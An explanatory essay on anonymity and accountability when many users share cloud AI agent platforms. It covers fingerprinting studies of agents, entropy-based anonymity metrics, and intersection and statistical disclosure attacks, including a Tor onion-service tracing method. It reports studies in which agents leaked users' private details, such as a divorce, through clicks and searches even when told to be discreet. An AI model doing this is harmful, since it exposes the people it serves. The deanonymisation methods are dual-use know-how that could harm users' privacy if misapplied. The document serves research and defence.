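# Accountability and anonymity when many users share the same AI agent infrastructure

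## Who sees what when an agent acts for a user

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, comparing prices and placing orders. Some people run agents on their own machines, while others use a service that runs them on servers shared by all its customers. The agent platform is the company that provides such a service, a user is any person or organisation an agent acts for, and a session is one continuous run of an agent for one user.

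When agents run on shared servers, requests from thousands of people reach a website from one company's machines, through the same browser software, and the site often cannot tell one person's session from another's. This protects the privacy of ordinary users, but it also hides the few who use an agent to cheat or steal. Computer scientists have studied anonymity in networks, and its conflict with accountability, since the 1980s, and their concepts apply to agents with little change.

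Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, and in a given hour 10,000 of them have sessions on one shop's website. Of these, 9,999 are browsing or buying, and one is testing 600 stolen card numbers by trying to pay with each to find out which still work. The shop's options for responding depend on what each company along the way can see.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's paid service ChatGPT Work includes a cloud browser that can, for example, shop for running shoes on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps its cookies and logins apart from those on the user's device. By default it requests the user's permission before it opens a new site, and it does so again before a payment. If the shop requires a password, the user types it into a form that goes straight to the remote browser, so the model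 never sees it. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, reports that the product also provides a full Chrome browser, an environment that runs code with internet access, and a file store that persists between sessions and held 171 folders in Willison's case.

The platform therefore sees almost the whole task and can keep what it sees. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the predecessor product, describes how that service handled data. OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed them within 90 days. Authorised staff could open them to investigate abuse or handle legal matters. Business customers' compliance logs contained the conversations but not the agent's individual actions, so an employer could read an employee's requests but not see what the agent then did on the shop's site.

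At each step, the agent sends the task and the current page to a language model, hosted by the model provider, which returns the next action. OpenAI is both the platform and the provider. When a start-up runs the agents and buys access to another company's model, the provider receives the session's content under the start-up's account and may never learn who the user is. Another company may supply the browser. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* mentions two such suppliers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, alongside one of Cloudflare's own products.

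The networks in between see less, but they can still infer things about the user from the agent's traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied what an internet provider could learn by watching an agent that runs on a customer's own machine. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains for one research task. From the addresses and timing alone, the researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt and, over several sessions, up to 19 of 32 personal traits. A shared platform hides these visits from the user's internet provider, which sees only an encrypted connection to the platform. Beyond the platform, an observer sees the traffic of many users mixed together.

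When the request reaches the shop, it carries three headers that together form a digital signature, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Any site can check the signature to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT, but none of the headers identifies the user. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), a draft at the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, proposes a signing key that belongs to the company providing the agent. A site can then tell which service sent the request, but not which user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes that agent as an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does, so the company that signs a request is not the one that decides what the agent does.

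Only 7 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) publish stable browser identifiers and IP address ranges that let a site verify them. Six imitate an ordinary Chrome user on a home or local connection. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only one that signed its requests.

A site can also learn things that nobody meant to send. In the running example in *AgentTell* (2026), an agent reads its user's job title in a staff directory and then looks for useful material on a second website. It has been told not to share personal details with any site. The second site offers collections for particular occupations alongside a neutral "Browse general resources" option. If the agent opens the accountants' collection, it discloses the user's occupation, even though the browser kept the two sites' data strictly separate.

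| Party | What it can observe | What it can record | Can it name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's internet provider | An encrypted connection to the platform | Subscriber, times, volume of data | Yes, but it cannot see which sites the agent visits |
| Agent platform | The task, the pages, the agent's actions, the user's account | Chats, browsing history, screenshots, files | Yes, if the account details are genuine |
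| Model provider, if separate | The task and page content that reach the model, and the model's replies | Inputs and outputs under the platform's account | Usually not, unless the content gives the name away |
| Remote-browser company, if separate | Pages, clicks and cookies in the browser | Browser logs under the platform's account | Usually not, with the same exception |
| Network between platform and site | Both addresses, timing, volume | Traffic records | No |
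| Site, and any company that filters its traffic | Requests, sender's address, any signature, whatever the agent types | Server logs, orders, card attempts, cookies | Only if the user signs in or gives a true name |

Only the platform sees both the user's account and the agent's actions on the shop's site. A model provider that is a separate company has neither the shop's order records nor the user's name, which matters when someone has to investigate an incident.

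### Anonymous to whom

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) provides the standard vocabulary. It defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, the anonymity set. For an action, the set consists of everyone who might have performed it. The observer is traditionally called the "attacker", but the term implies no moral judgement and includes, for example, a shop that investigates fraud.

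Who might have performed an action depends on what the observer knows, which is why they write that "anonymity is relative with respect to the attacker". To the shop, any of the 10,000 users with a session that hour could have entered a given card number. To a journalist who hears only that somebody on the platform did it, it could have been any of 1,000,000 users. The platform ran the session and holds the account, so it can narrow the possibilities to one user. Hansen describes a close parallel in an IETF draft on privacy terms, where a caller who uses an intermediary for internet telephony is anonymous among all the people who use that intermediary, though other parts of the message may still identify the caller.

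The size of the anonymity set can be misleading. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a system may give its users strong anonymity overall while a few "likely suspects" have hardly any, and that adding more members to the set does nothing for those few. They suggest using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to quantify the overall strength. If an observer forgets nothing, the set for a given action can shrink but not grow.

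Two actions are unlinkable when the observer cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related, in particular whether the same user performed both. With 10,000 equally likely users, two card attempts are unlinkable to the shop if it must put the chance that one user made both at about 1 in 10,000. The shop can link actions without identifying the user, since it might establish that one user made all 600 attempts without knowing which one.

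Such linking often relies on a pseudonym, an identifier other than a real name. Pfitzmann and Hansen sort pseudonyms by how widely the holder uses them. A transaction pseudonym is used once, so it links nothing. A relationship pseudonym is used with only one partner, and a person pseudonym, such as an identity-card number, is used in many contexts. A cookie in a cloud browser works much like a relationship pseudonym, since one shop can recognise a returning visitor by it but another shop cannot. Pfitzmann and Hansen also sort pseudonyms by who knows the holder. A bank account number is a pseudonym to most people, but the bank can look up the name, and an agent platform can do the same with its own account numbers.

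### What the shop knows and what it wants

At the end of the hour, the shop has a record of 600 attempted payments, with times, amounts and the banks' replies. The names on the cards are the victims'. If the platform signs its requests, the shop can also verify that they came from the platform's machines. It still does not know which user directed the attempts, and it cannot be sure that one user directed them all unless a cookie or login links them.

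The platform could look up the user, and it saw an agent filling in a checkout form, but it may not know which of the cards their owners later reported as stolen. It needs that information from the shop before it can act.

The shop wants four things: an end to the attempts, a limit on how many cards any one user can try, a name to give the police, and its money back if it shipped goods against a stolen card. People use "accountability" for all four, but the first two do not require anyone's name. To stop the tester, the shop or the platform only needs to recognise the same user at the next attempt and refuse. To enforce a limit, someone has to count attempts per user, which a pseudonym makes possible.

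Identifying the person requires a name, and redress usually does too, because somebody has to pay the claim. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe substitutes for a name in redress. A user can attach funds to a pseudonym to compensate a victim. An identity broker, a third party that has checked who the pseudonym's holder is, can promise to reveal the name under conditions set in advance. A liability broker can settle the debt on the holder's behalf. Each of these must be set up before the harm occurs, and a deposit covers losses only up to its amount.

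Whether blocking and counting amount to accountability depends on the definition. Butler Lampson defined accountability as the ability to hold an entity responsible for its actions, which seems to require knowing who the entity is. In *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) found that much earlier work either required lasting, known identities or equated accountability with exposing violators' identities. They proposed a broader definition, under which an entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is a non-zero probability that it is or could be punished. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than it would have been without the violation.

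Their example of punishment without identification is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks losing a bargain. If the policy is to bid truthfully, the auction's rules punish violations without anyone needing to know who broke the policy, or even that someone did.

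By this definition, a block counts as accountability only if it leaves the card tester worse off. A tester who can open a new free account in a minute is no worse off, so accountability without names depends on how hard it is to return under a new identity. Any nonzero chance of punishment also satisfies the definition, though a one-in-a-million chance of losing an account will not deter a thief much. In a companion paper, *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues considered whether "deterrence" might be the better general term, and for the shop it probably is.

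### Infrastructure outside the agent

Much research on harmful agents tries to change the agent, for instance by training it to refuse. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, consider this useful but insufficient. They compare it to driver training, which does not remove the need for traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. In a summary of the paper, they note that alignment techniques cannot assure the other party to a transaction that a human will be held responsible for an illegal instruction. They define agent infrastructure as systems and protocols outside the agent that attribute its actions, shape its dealings with others, and help to detect and repair harm.

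The most important measure for the shop's problem is what Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Someone authenticates the legal identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues stress that this does not mean publishing the name. A trusted intermediary can hold it and release it when there is cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or can confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. They pair this with agent IDs, which identify a single running instance of an agent, meaning the agent as set up for one user with its own history and tools. Existing identifiers do this badly because several users may share an IP address, and the login tokens that sites issue today work for only one service, so they cannot show that the same agent caused trouble at two shops.

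Other items in their catalogue would help the shop more directly. With a separate channel for agent traffic, it could suspend agents for an hour without affecting its human customers. An incident-reporting system would send its complaint to someone who could act on it, and a rollback mechanism would void the bad payments. But as Chan and colleagues observe, the victim of an anonymous agent may have little to report that would help an investigation. The shop, for example, could report only 600 card numbers, a list of times and the name of the platform.

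Their paper is a research agenda and tests none of this. It describes several risks. Databases of identities leak, and people who fear exposure may not blow the whistle or voice unusual ideas. An attacker can use an agent's ID to single out its user. The paper does not settle who may ask an intermediary for a name, on what grounds, or which actions are worth linking to a person, since tracing every mouse click is probably infeasible.

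*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, arguing that a user's agent should normally be free to do whatever the user may do, but in return must identify itself and state on whose behalf it acts. Otherwise a site cannot distinguish an agent with a customer's valid login from a malicious bot. This is a real problem for sites, but taken literally, the rule would give the shop the names of 9,999 people who only looked at shoes. Proof that some accountable person stands behind the agent would solve much of the problem, and Chan and colleagues' intermediary could supply that proof without the name.

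## Why one user's agent session looks like another's

Websites have long told visitors apart without asking for names. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), they use the network address, the browser's description of itself, an account if the visitor has one, and other technical and behavioural traits that together form a fingerprint by which a site recognises a client. This method works fairly well for people because their devices differ, but badly for agents on a shared platform, because the platform typically starts every session by loading the same image, a stored copy of an operating system and browser, onto a fresh virtual machine.

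Estimates of how many human visitors have a unique browser vary with when and how researchers measured. In 2009 Mayer collected a few settings from 1,328 browsers and could single out 96% of them, according to the survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019). About a year later the Panopticlick project gathered more than 470,000 fingerprints, of which 83.6% were unique, according to *Uncovering Fingerprinting Networks* (2022). *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) cites later work in which the rate was down to 35.7%, largely because browsers had dropped the plug-ins that revealed so much detail, though studies that collected many more attributes again found rates above 80%. The most recent American figure, from *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024), is that about 60% of 8,400 users were unique on 13 standard attributes. At that rate, roughly 6,000 of 10,000 human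 visitors would have a browser unlike any other in the shop's log.

Agents are much more uniform, which hides one user among others. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) points out that this uniformity also makes agents easier to spot as a group, so a site can tell that an agent is at work.

### Two experiments with agents on a test website

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They tested seven agents on it, running 1,000 trials per agent across the three tasks. Two of the agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, run in the cloud. The other five ran on the researchers' own computers: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own devices. A script on each page recorded 418 browser features,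 such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 behavioural features, such as the time between keystrokes.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used their framework MARK to record the timing of requests, the details of the encrypted connection, the headers on each request, and behaviour on the page. They ran six agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) 30 times each through seven pages, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers.

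### From the network address to the mouse pointer

An American home connection keeps the same network address for about 19 days on average, according to figures cited by Crichton and colleagues. That is long enough for a shop to count one household's card attempts. Cloud agents instead connect from the platform's addresses. Cloudflare expects agent traffic to concentrate on a smaller range of addresses, which identify the platform but little else. The platform signs all its customers' requests with the same key, so the signature doesn't distinguish one customer from another either.

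Before a page loads, the browser opens an encrypted connection using the TLS protocol. Its opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Each request then carries HTTP headers that describe the browser and sometimes the person, such as their preferred languages. Among human visitors, these details vary with the device, browser version and settings. Kang and colleagues found that the order of encryption methods split their six agents into just two groups, probably according to whether the host computer had special hardware for one of the methods, which a cloud service's customer can't control. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents all omitted the language header. Their connection details and headers were so similar that a classifier given only one or the other never labelled a Gemini run correctly.

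The effect of a shared image is clearest in the browser and the machine it runs on. In the FP-Agent data, the 56 students produced 57 different browser fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent produced seven in 1,000 trials, and the most common one appeared in 64% of them. Manus produced five, with one accounting for 97%. Manus reported no installed fonts and the UTC time zone, whereas a person's laptop usually reports the local time zone and any fonts its owner has added.

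If the shop's 10,000 agent sessions had the same mix of fingerprints as ChatGPT Agent's 1,000 trials, about 6,400 would share a single fingerprint. One research team ran all the trials, so the seven fingerprints reflect differences among the platform's machines and changes to its software over time, rather than differences among users. Two card attempts with different fingerprints probably came from different sessions, but the same user could have started both.

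People also type, scroll and point in their own ways, and researchers have used these habits to recognise individuals. The students averaged 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with wide variation, and moved their pointers in continuous curves. When an agent does the work, it types, scrolls and points instead of the user. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, Manus typed evenly and far faster than a person can, and all seven agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Scrolling varied by product, which Wang and colleagues attribute to whether the agent reads the page's code or works from screenshots. Pace also depended on design. In the MARK recordings, Claude sent requests quickly and steadily, while ChatGPT worked in bursts with long pauses between them.

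Some of this behaviour comes from the language model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained classifiers on clicks and other on-page actions to identify which of 14 models was driving an agent, with an F1 score of up to 96% (F1 combines how often a classifier's labels are right with how many true cases it finds). If a platform lets its users choose a model, that choice could divide them into smaller groups, and someone who picks a rarely used model would be grouped with fewer other users.

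### When the agent runs on the user's own computer

An agent running in the user's own browser has the same IP address and device traits as the user. For most of the local agents in FP-Agent, the number of fingerprints closely followed the number of computers they ran on. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the researchers' MacBook. Browser traits therefore tend to identify the machine but not the product when an agent runs locally, and the product but not the user's machine when it runs in the cloud.

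A local agent that works inside someone's everyday browser also inherits that person's extensions and website logins, which a fresh virtual machine lacks. *To Extend or not to Extend* (2018) used data from more than 16,000 visitors to examine how far browser extensions and logins distinguish people.

If the card tester ran an agent at home, the 600 attempts would come from one household's address and one fairly recognisable browser, and the shop could block them with little effect on anyone else. On the shared platform, blocking the shared address or browser would also block thousands of honest customers. Those customers gain privacy from sharing the platform, since a local agent would expose their device to every site it visits.

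Users have less privacy from their own internet providers than the encrypted connection suggests. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between users and 50 agents. Using only the size and timing of the data, they identified the agent correctly 86.7% of the time when it had to be one of the 50. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the mix of agents each person used. For 49 real participants, the correct category was among the top three guesses, out of 12 categories, 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But these were specialised agents, for tasks such as diagnosing disease or searching the scientific literature. Using one general-purpose agent for everything would reveal less about a person's job.

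### Recognising the product

In both experiments, classifiers were trained to identify which agent produced a session, or whether a person did. The F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were as follows.

| Traits the classifier could use | FP-Agent | FP-Agent, on a task left out of training | MARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Encrypted connection | – | – | 0.74 |
| Request headers | – | – | 0.79 |
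| Browser and machine | 0.82 | – | – |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All of these together | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 1.00 |

Classification relies mostly on behaviour in both. The middle column better indicates what a real shop could expect, because the shop's pages will differ from those used to train any classifier. When Wang and colleagues tested on a task that was not in the training data, behaviour alone became much less reliable, but adding browser traits recovered most of the loss.

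MARK's 100% accuracy needs similar caution. Before each round of testing, Kang and colleagues trained the classifier on 29 runs of every agent on the same seven pages, which they had designed to bring out differences. One page, for example, had a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Human participants used a researcher's laptop to keep their own addresses out of the logs, so the connection traits that MARK associates with humans may partly be those of one computer. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its accuracy to decline as the products change.

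A shop that wants to act during a session needs to classify the visitor quickly. MARK's combined classifier reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. It relied mainly on connection and header data, since a visitor has done little on the page by then. FP-Agent's classifier needed about a minute of activity to get close to its best performance.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with Cloudflare's free bot management, turning on both of its controls for AI traffic. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT, but for Claude and Comet these came from the companies' servers, and the agent kept working in the local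 browser. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on the same seven, and they did not test Cloudflare's paid products. The comparison still shows that a small shop on the free plan cannot rely on it to detect agents that do not identify themselves.

A perfect classifier of this kind would let the shop separate the platform's 10,000 sessions from those of human customers and other companies' agents, which would be useful if the platform did not sign its requests. All 10,000 users would still be in the same anonymity set, however. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that MARK will class two agents as the same system if their back ends and decision-making are identical, as they normally are for two customers of one platform.

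Both experiments used the same instructions for every run of a task, so the recordings contain no differences between users for a classifier to detect. The results therefore don't show that it is impossible to tell those customers apart.

### What the user still contributes

Sessions from two users of the same agent differ mainly in what the users ask for and what information they provide. An order usually gives the shop a name, a delivery address and a payment card. A login connects the session to an account and its past purchases. If a user has scheduled the agent to check a price at seven every Monday, the shop may recognise the visits as a series even without a login.

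These traces identify honest customers far better than they identify the card tester, the user the shop most wants to find. The card tester enters the victims' names and doesn't need anything delivered, so may be among those of the 10,000 users who leave the least personal information.

The shop does not receive the user's prompt, but the agent's actions can reveal parts of it, as when the agent opened the accountants' collection. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on Amazon and eBay, using 180 shopping tasks that mixed necessary details with irrelevant ones. In one example, a user with diabetes wants affordable glucose test strips, and the emails and chats available to the agent also mention a recent divorce. The agent might type "recently divorced" into the search box, or "single mom", which implies it. It might also click a filter or browse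 a section that reveals the divorce.

In 1,080 runs with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, agents disclosed private details five times as often through clicks and navigation as through typed text. Telling the agents to be discreet did not stop this and sometimes made it worse. Removing irrelevant details beforehand reduced disclosure and raised task success by up to 17.9%. Roh and colleagues planted the private details on purpose, and the models are now old, so the counts are a poor guide to how often today's agents do this in ordinary use. The runs do show that a site can learn personal facts from an agent whose browser and typing are the same as everyone else's.

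Longer text can reveal a person's identity. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) had an agent search the web to try to identify people from redacted interviews about how they use AI in their research. In one case, the agent matched an interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public scholar profile, then used clues about the person's role to narrow down the likely author. The platform and the model provider hold this kind of text for every user, but a shop receives it only when the agent writes something long, such as a complaint to customer service.

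### Whether browsing habits survive

The websites people choose to visit are a strong identifier. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) examined 2,148 German users and found that a person's four most visited domains were enough to set them apart from everyone else in the data.

Crichton and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, using 25 months of records from a Japanese security company's browser toolbar, which had about 150,000 users a day. They counted each user's daily visits to the 10,000 most popular sites, gave more weight to sites that few others visited, and trained a neural network to identify the user from a day's visits. They then studied cases where a tracker loses track of a user, for instance because the user has deleted a cookie. Across this and two older datasets, users lost 78–85% of their anonymity on average within five page requests, or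 15 to 60 seconds of browsing. This means the tracker could rule out about four-fifths of the people the user might have been.

With a full day's browsing and 150,000 users, more than 55% of sessions left fewer than ten candidate users. A minority of sessions remained almost completely anonymous, which raised the average to about 8,000 candidates.

The shop could not do this by itself, because the method requires an observer who follows people across many sites, such as an advertising network or an internet provider. The observer also needs an identifier that shows which visits belong to the same person, and Crichton and colleagues assume that the tracker has one. An IP address and browser fingerprint shared by thousands of cloud sessions would not single out one user's visits, so an advertising network would probably need a cookie in the user's cloud browser.

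An agent also may not reproduce its user's habits. Crichton and colleagues found that frequent visits to niche sites made people much easier to identify, while visiting a wider variety of sites protected them. An agent looking for running shoes may just work through the search results, so two users who make the same request could get much the same list of shops.

The topic of the request would still be visible. Jeong and colleagues inferred personas' traits from a local agent's visits, and the inferences held up even with 40% of the record masked. But the personas were invented, and knowing someone's traits still falls short of identifying them among 10,000 people.

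*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) comes closer to testing whether one user's agent can be told from another's. It gave language-model agents different personas, had them browse many sites in a real browser, and found that patterns in the encrypted traffic distinguished the personas. However, these agents simulated human visitors, and their personas guided their decisions throughout. A user who types one sentence about shoes gives the agent much less information. Neither experiment followed real people's agents for several weeks and tried to match one week's sessions with the next, so it is still unknown whether an agent's browsing identifies its user as quickly as the user's own browsing would.

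## How to measure an anonymity set and how repeated observation shrinks it

At the end of the hour, the shop has a log of 10,000 sessions from one platform and wants to know which of them tested the stolen cards. The shop could link these sessions to the platform even if the platform did not sign its requests, because sites can tell agent products apart, as Kang and colleagues showed. Describing the tester as "one in 10,000" is correct only if the shop has no reason to suspect one session more than another, and it usually has some. For example, thousands of sessions may have ended in an ordinary purchase, while one may have begun a minute before the first stolen card number arrived.

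### Why counting members misleads

In 2002, two research groups independently proposed measuring the probability an observer assigns to each possible sender, instead of counting the members of the set. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, showed that a count can be badly misleading. Their example is a pool mix. A mix is a server that collects messages from many senders and forwards them in random order, so that an observer cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones. A pool mix also holds back some messages at random each round and adds them to the next batch. A message can in principle stay in the pool forever, so any outgoing message could have come from anyone who ever used the server. With N new senders each round, the anonymity set after k rounds has N × k + 1 members (the extra one is the mix itself, which starts with dummy messages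 in its pool). The set grows without limit even if the pool is tiny, but almost all of its members are very unlikely senders, because a message from fifty rounds ago has almost certainly left.

Their alternative is entropy, the measure that Pfitzmann and Hansen also suggest. If the observer gives each user a probability p of having performed the action, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all users. The result is in bits. It is zero when the observer is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N users are equally likely. Eight equally likely users give 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right one. Raising 2 to the power H turns bits back into people: 2^H is the number of equally likely users who would leave the observer just as uncertain. Serjantov and Danezis gave the name "effective size" to H itself, but a number of users is easier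 to picture.

Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, divided H by its maximum to get a degree of anonymity, H/log₂ N, which runs from 0 to 1. This makes systems of different sizes comparable, but a set of only two equally likely users gets a perfect score. They tentatively suggested 0.8 as an acceptable minimum and, like Pfitzmann and Hansen, insisted that any result holds only for a stated attacker.

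Here is how the measures come out for the shop under four different states of belief.

| What the shop believes | H (bits) | Effective size, 2^H | Degree of anonymity | Chance that the best guess is right | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions, all equally likely | 13.3 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 sessions, one with probability 1/10 | 12.4 | about 5,500 | 0.94 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
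| 10,000 sessions, one with probability 1/2 | 7.6 | about 200 | 0.58 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 2 sessions, equally likely | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

In the third row, the main suspect contributes ½ × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The other 9,999 sessions each have a probability of 1/19,998 and together contribute ½ × log₂ 19,998, or 7.1 bits. A shop that accuses its main suspect will be right half the time, even though an effective size of 200 seems to offer reasonable protection.

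Tóth, Hornák and Vajda use this kind of case to criticize entropy in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*. They calculated that 101 users, one of whom has a probability of one half, have the same entropy as 20 equally likely users. An attacker would guess correctly half the time in the first group, but only one time in twenty in the second. Dividing entropy by its maximum does not solve the problem. In the second row of the table, the degree of anonymity is 0.94, although one user is a thousand times as suspect as an average member of the set. Tóth and colleagues argue that users care about their own exposure, not the average, so the measure should be the highest probability that the attacker can assign to anyone. Its negative logarithm, −log₂ of the largest p, is the min-entropy in the last column. They also proved that H is never lower than the min-entropy, so a guaranteed minimum for min-entropy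 also holds for entropy, but not the other way round.

If the shop will act against whoever looks most suspicious, the relevant number is the min-entropy, which describes the risk. If it plans to work through the candidates one by one, the relevant number is H, which roughly measures how much more it needs to learn.

Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* that information lowers entropy on average over everything the observer might find out, but a particular finding can raise it. Suppose the shop gives one suspect a probability of one half, then learns that this person was buying shoes with their own card. This rules out the suspect and leaves the other 9,999 sessions equally likely, so H rises from 7.6 bits to 13.3.

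Users can also lose anonymity through what other people disclose. Serjantov and Danezis describe an arrangement of mixes in which five people send messages. An attacker who learns that one of the first four wrote to a certain recipient can deduce whom the fifth wrote to. On the shop's site, every customer who logs in and pays with a valid card can be ruled out as a suspect. If 6,000 do so, the tester has 3,999 other people to hide among, and so does anyone who was browsing without an account for a private reason.

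### Intersecting the lists from several incidents

A card tester who succeeds once will probably come back, and each return gives an observer another list of people who were present. The intersection attack combines these lists:

1. At the first incident, the observer lists everyone who was active at the time. Call this list A₁.
2. At the next incident, the observer makes a new list, A₂, and keeps only the people who are on both.
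3. The observer repeats this for every later incident. After t incidents, the candidates are A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₜ.

The culprit is on every list, while other people come and go.

The set can shrink very fast. Suppose that in any hour 1% of the platform's 1,000,000 users have a session on the shop's site, and that being there in one hour makes a user no more or less likely to be there in another. About 10,000 innocent users will be present at the first incident. The expected number who are present at every incident falls to about 100 after the second, 1 after the third and 0.01 after the fourth.

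Real customers have habits, however, so someone who was looking at shoes on Monday evening is much more likely than a random user to be back on Tuesday evening. If 30% of the remaining candidates return each time, the anonymity set shrinks from 10,000 at the first incident to 3,000, 900 and then 270 at the fourth, and its expected size falls below one at the ninth. The real set probably shrinks more slowly, because the candidates left after several incidents are increasingly the regulars, who return more often. A user whose agent checks a price every hour would never be ruled out.

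Constantinides and Vassiliou (2026), in *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services*, met the same obstacle in a test on Tor. Tor is a network of servers, called relays, run by volunteers. It normally passes a user's traffic through three relays, with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single relay knows both who the user is and which site they are visiting. Websites can also hide behind Tor, as onion services. An onion service keeps a chain of relays open for 18 to 24 hours to receive new visitors, whereas ordinary Tor connections last about ten minutes.

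The attacker contacts the service repeatedly and, in the second or so before each answer comes back, records every address to which the first relay in the chain sends data. The next relay must be among them. When only one address has appeared every time, the attacker starts watching the relay at that address instead, and repeats the process until they reach the service.

Constantinides and Vassiliou attacked only their own service, through relays that they ran themselves, and all six runs succeeded. A single step took 3 to 285 repetitions, and the whole chain took 60 to 382. With a 30-second pause between repetitions, the whole chain took between half an hour and a little over three hours, well within its lifetime. The slowest step was at a relay that Tor selects comparatively rarely, which should carry little other traffic. They suggest that another Tor user may have been sending a steady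 stream through the same relay and so kept reappearing on the lists, like the hourly price checker. They could not confirm this because they had kept no traffic records, to protect other users.

Police use the method too. The FBI once looked for a group of bank robbers by collecting the numbers of phones that had been near the banks during the robberies and searching for a phone that was on all the lists. It found one and arrested the owner. It also obtained the phone numbers of about 150,000 innocent people.

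This attack requires the lists, and the shop has nothing to intersect unless a cookie or login connects one of Monday's sessions with one of Tuesday's. The platform has the best lists, since it knows which accounts had sessions on which sites. If it also recorded what each session did, it can search for the card attempts directly, so it needs the intersection mainly when it has kept only the times. A user's internet provider knows when each of its subscribers connected to the platform. Its lists are much cruder, because they include people whose agents were on other sites and leave out anyone whose agent ran on a schedule while their computer was off.

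### Averaging when the culprit misses a list

A strict intersection fails if the culprit is missing from a single list, for example because they used a friend's account that day. Statistical disclosure avoids this by averaging the lists. Danezis developed it in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* to replace an earlier attack whose computing time grew exponentially with the number of messages.

In his model, a user called Alice sends one message per round through a mix, always to one of her m regular recipients. Each round contains b messages in total, and there are N possible recipients. The attacker sees who receives messages in each round but not which message came from Alice. Let v stand for Alice's probabilities of writing to each recipient and u for those of everyone else. Over many rounds, the average of what the attacker sees approaches

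(v + (b − 1)u) / b

The attacker knows b and has a good estimate of u, the steady background of other people's messages. The attacker can subtract that background to solve for v, which reveals Alice's regular recipients.

Danezis showed that this attack works only if Alice has fewer than N/(b − 1) regular recipients. Otherwise, other users' traffic hides hers. He also derived the number of rounds the attacker needs. As a rough example for agents, suppose an observer can see when a particular user is connected to the platform and which sites the platform contacts each minute. There are 10,000 possible sites, the platform makes 100 visits a minute, and the user has ten regular sites. By Danezis's formula, 64 minutes of observation would be enough to identify those sites with 95% confidence, and 144 minutes with 99%. If the platform made 10,000 visits a minute instead, his condition would fail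 for anyone with more than one regular site. A large platform therefore gives real protection against this attack, at least in the simple model.

Mathewson and Dingledine's *Practical Traffic Analysis* made the model more realistic. The attacker has to estimate the background from rounds in which Alice sends nothing, and Alice can send several messages at once, favour some recipients over others, and add dummy messages. In simulations with 65,536 possible recipients, 32 of whom were Alice's, these complications usually slowed the attack without stopping it, though in some settings the attacker had still not succeeded after a million rounds. An attacker who saw more than about 70% of the messages did almost as well as one who saw them all, but below 40% the number of rounds needed rose steeply. *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2019) reviews later versions of the attack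 and compares them mathematically.

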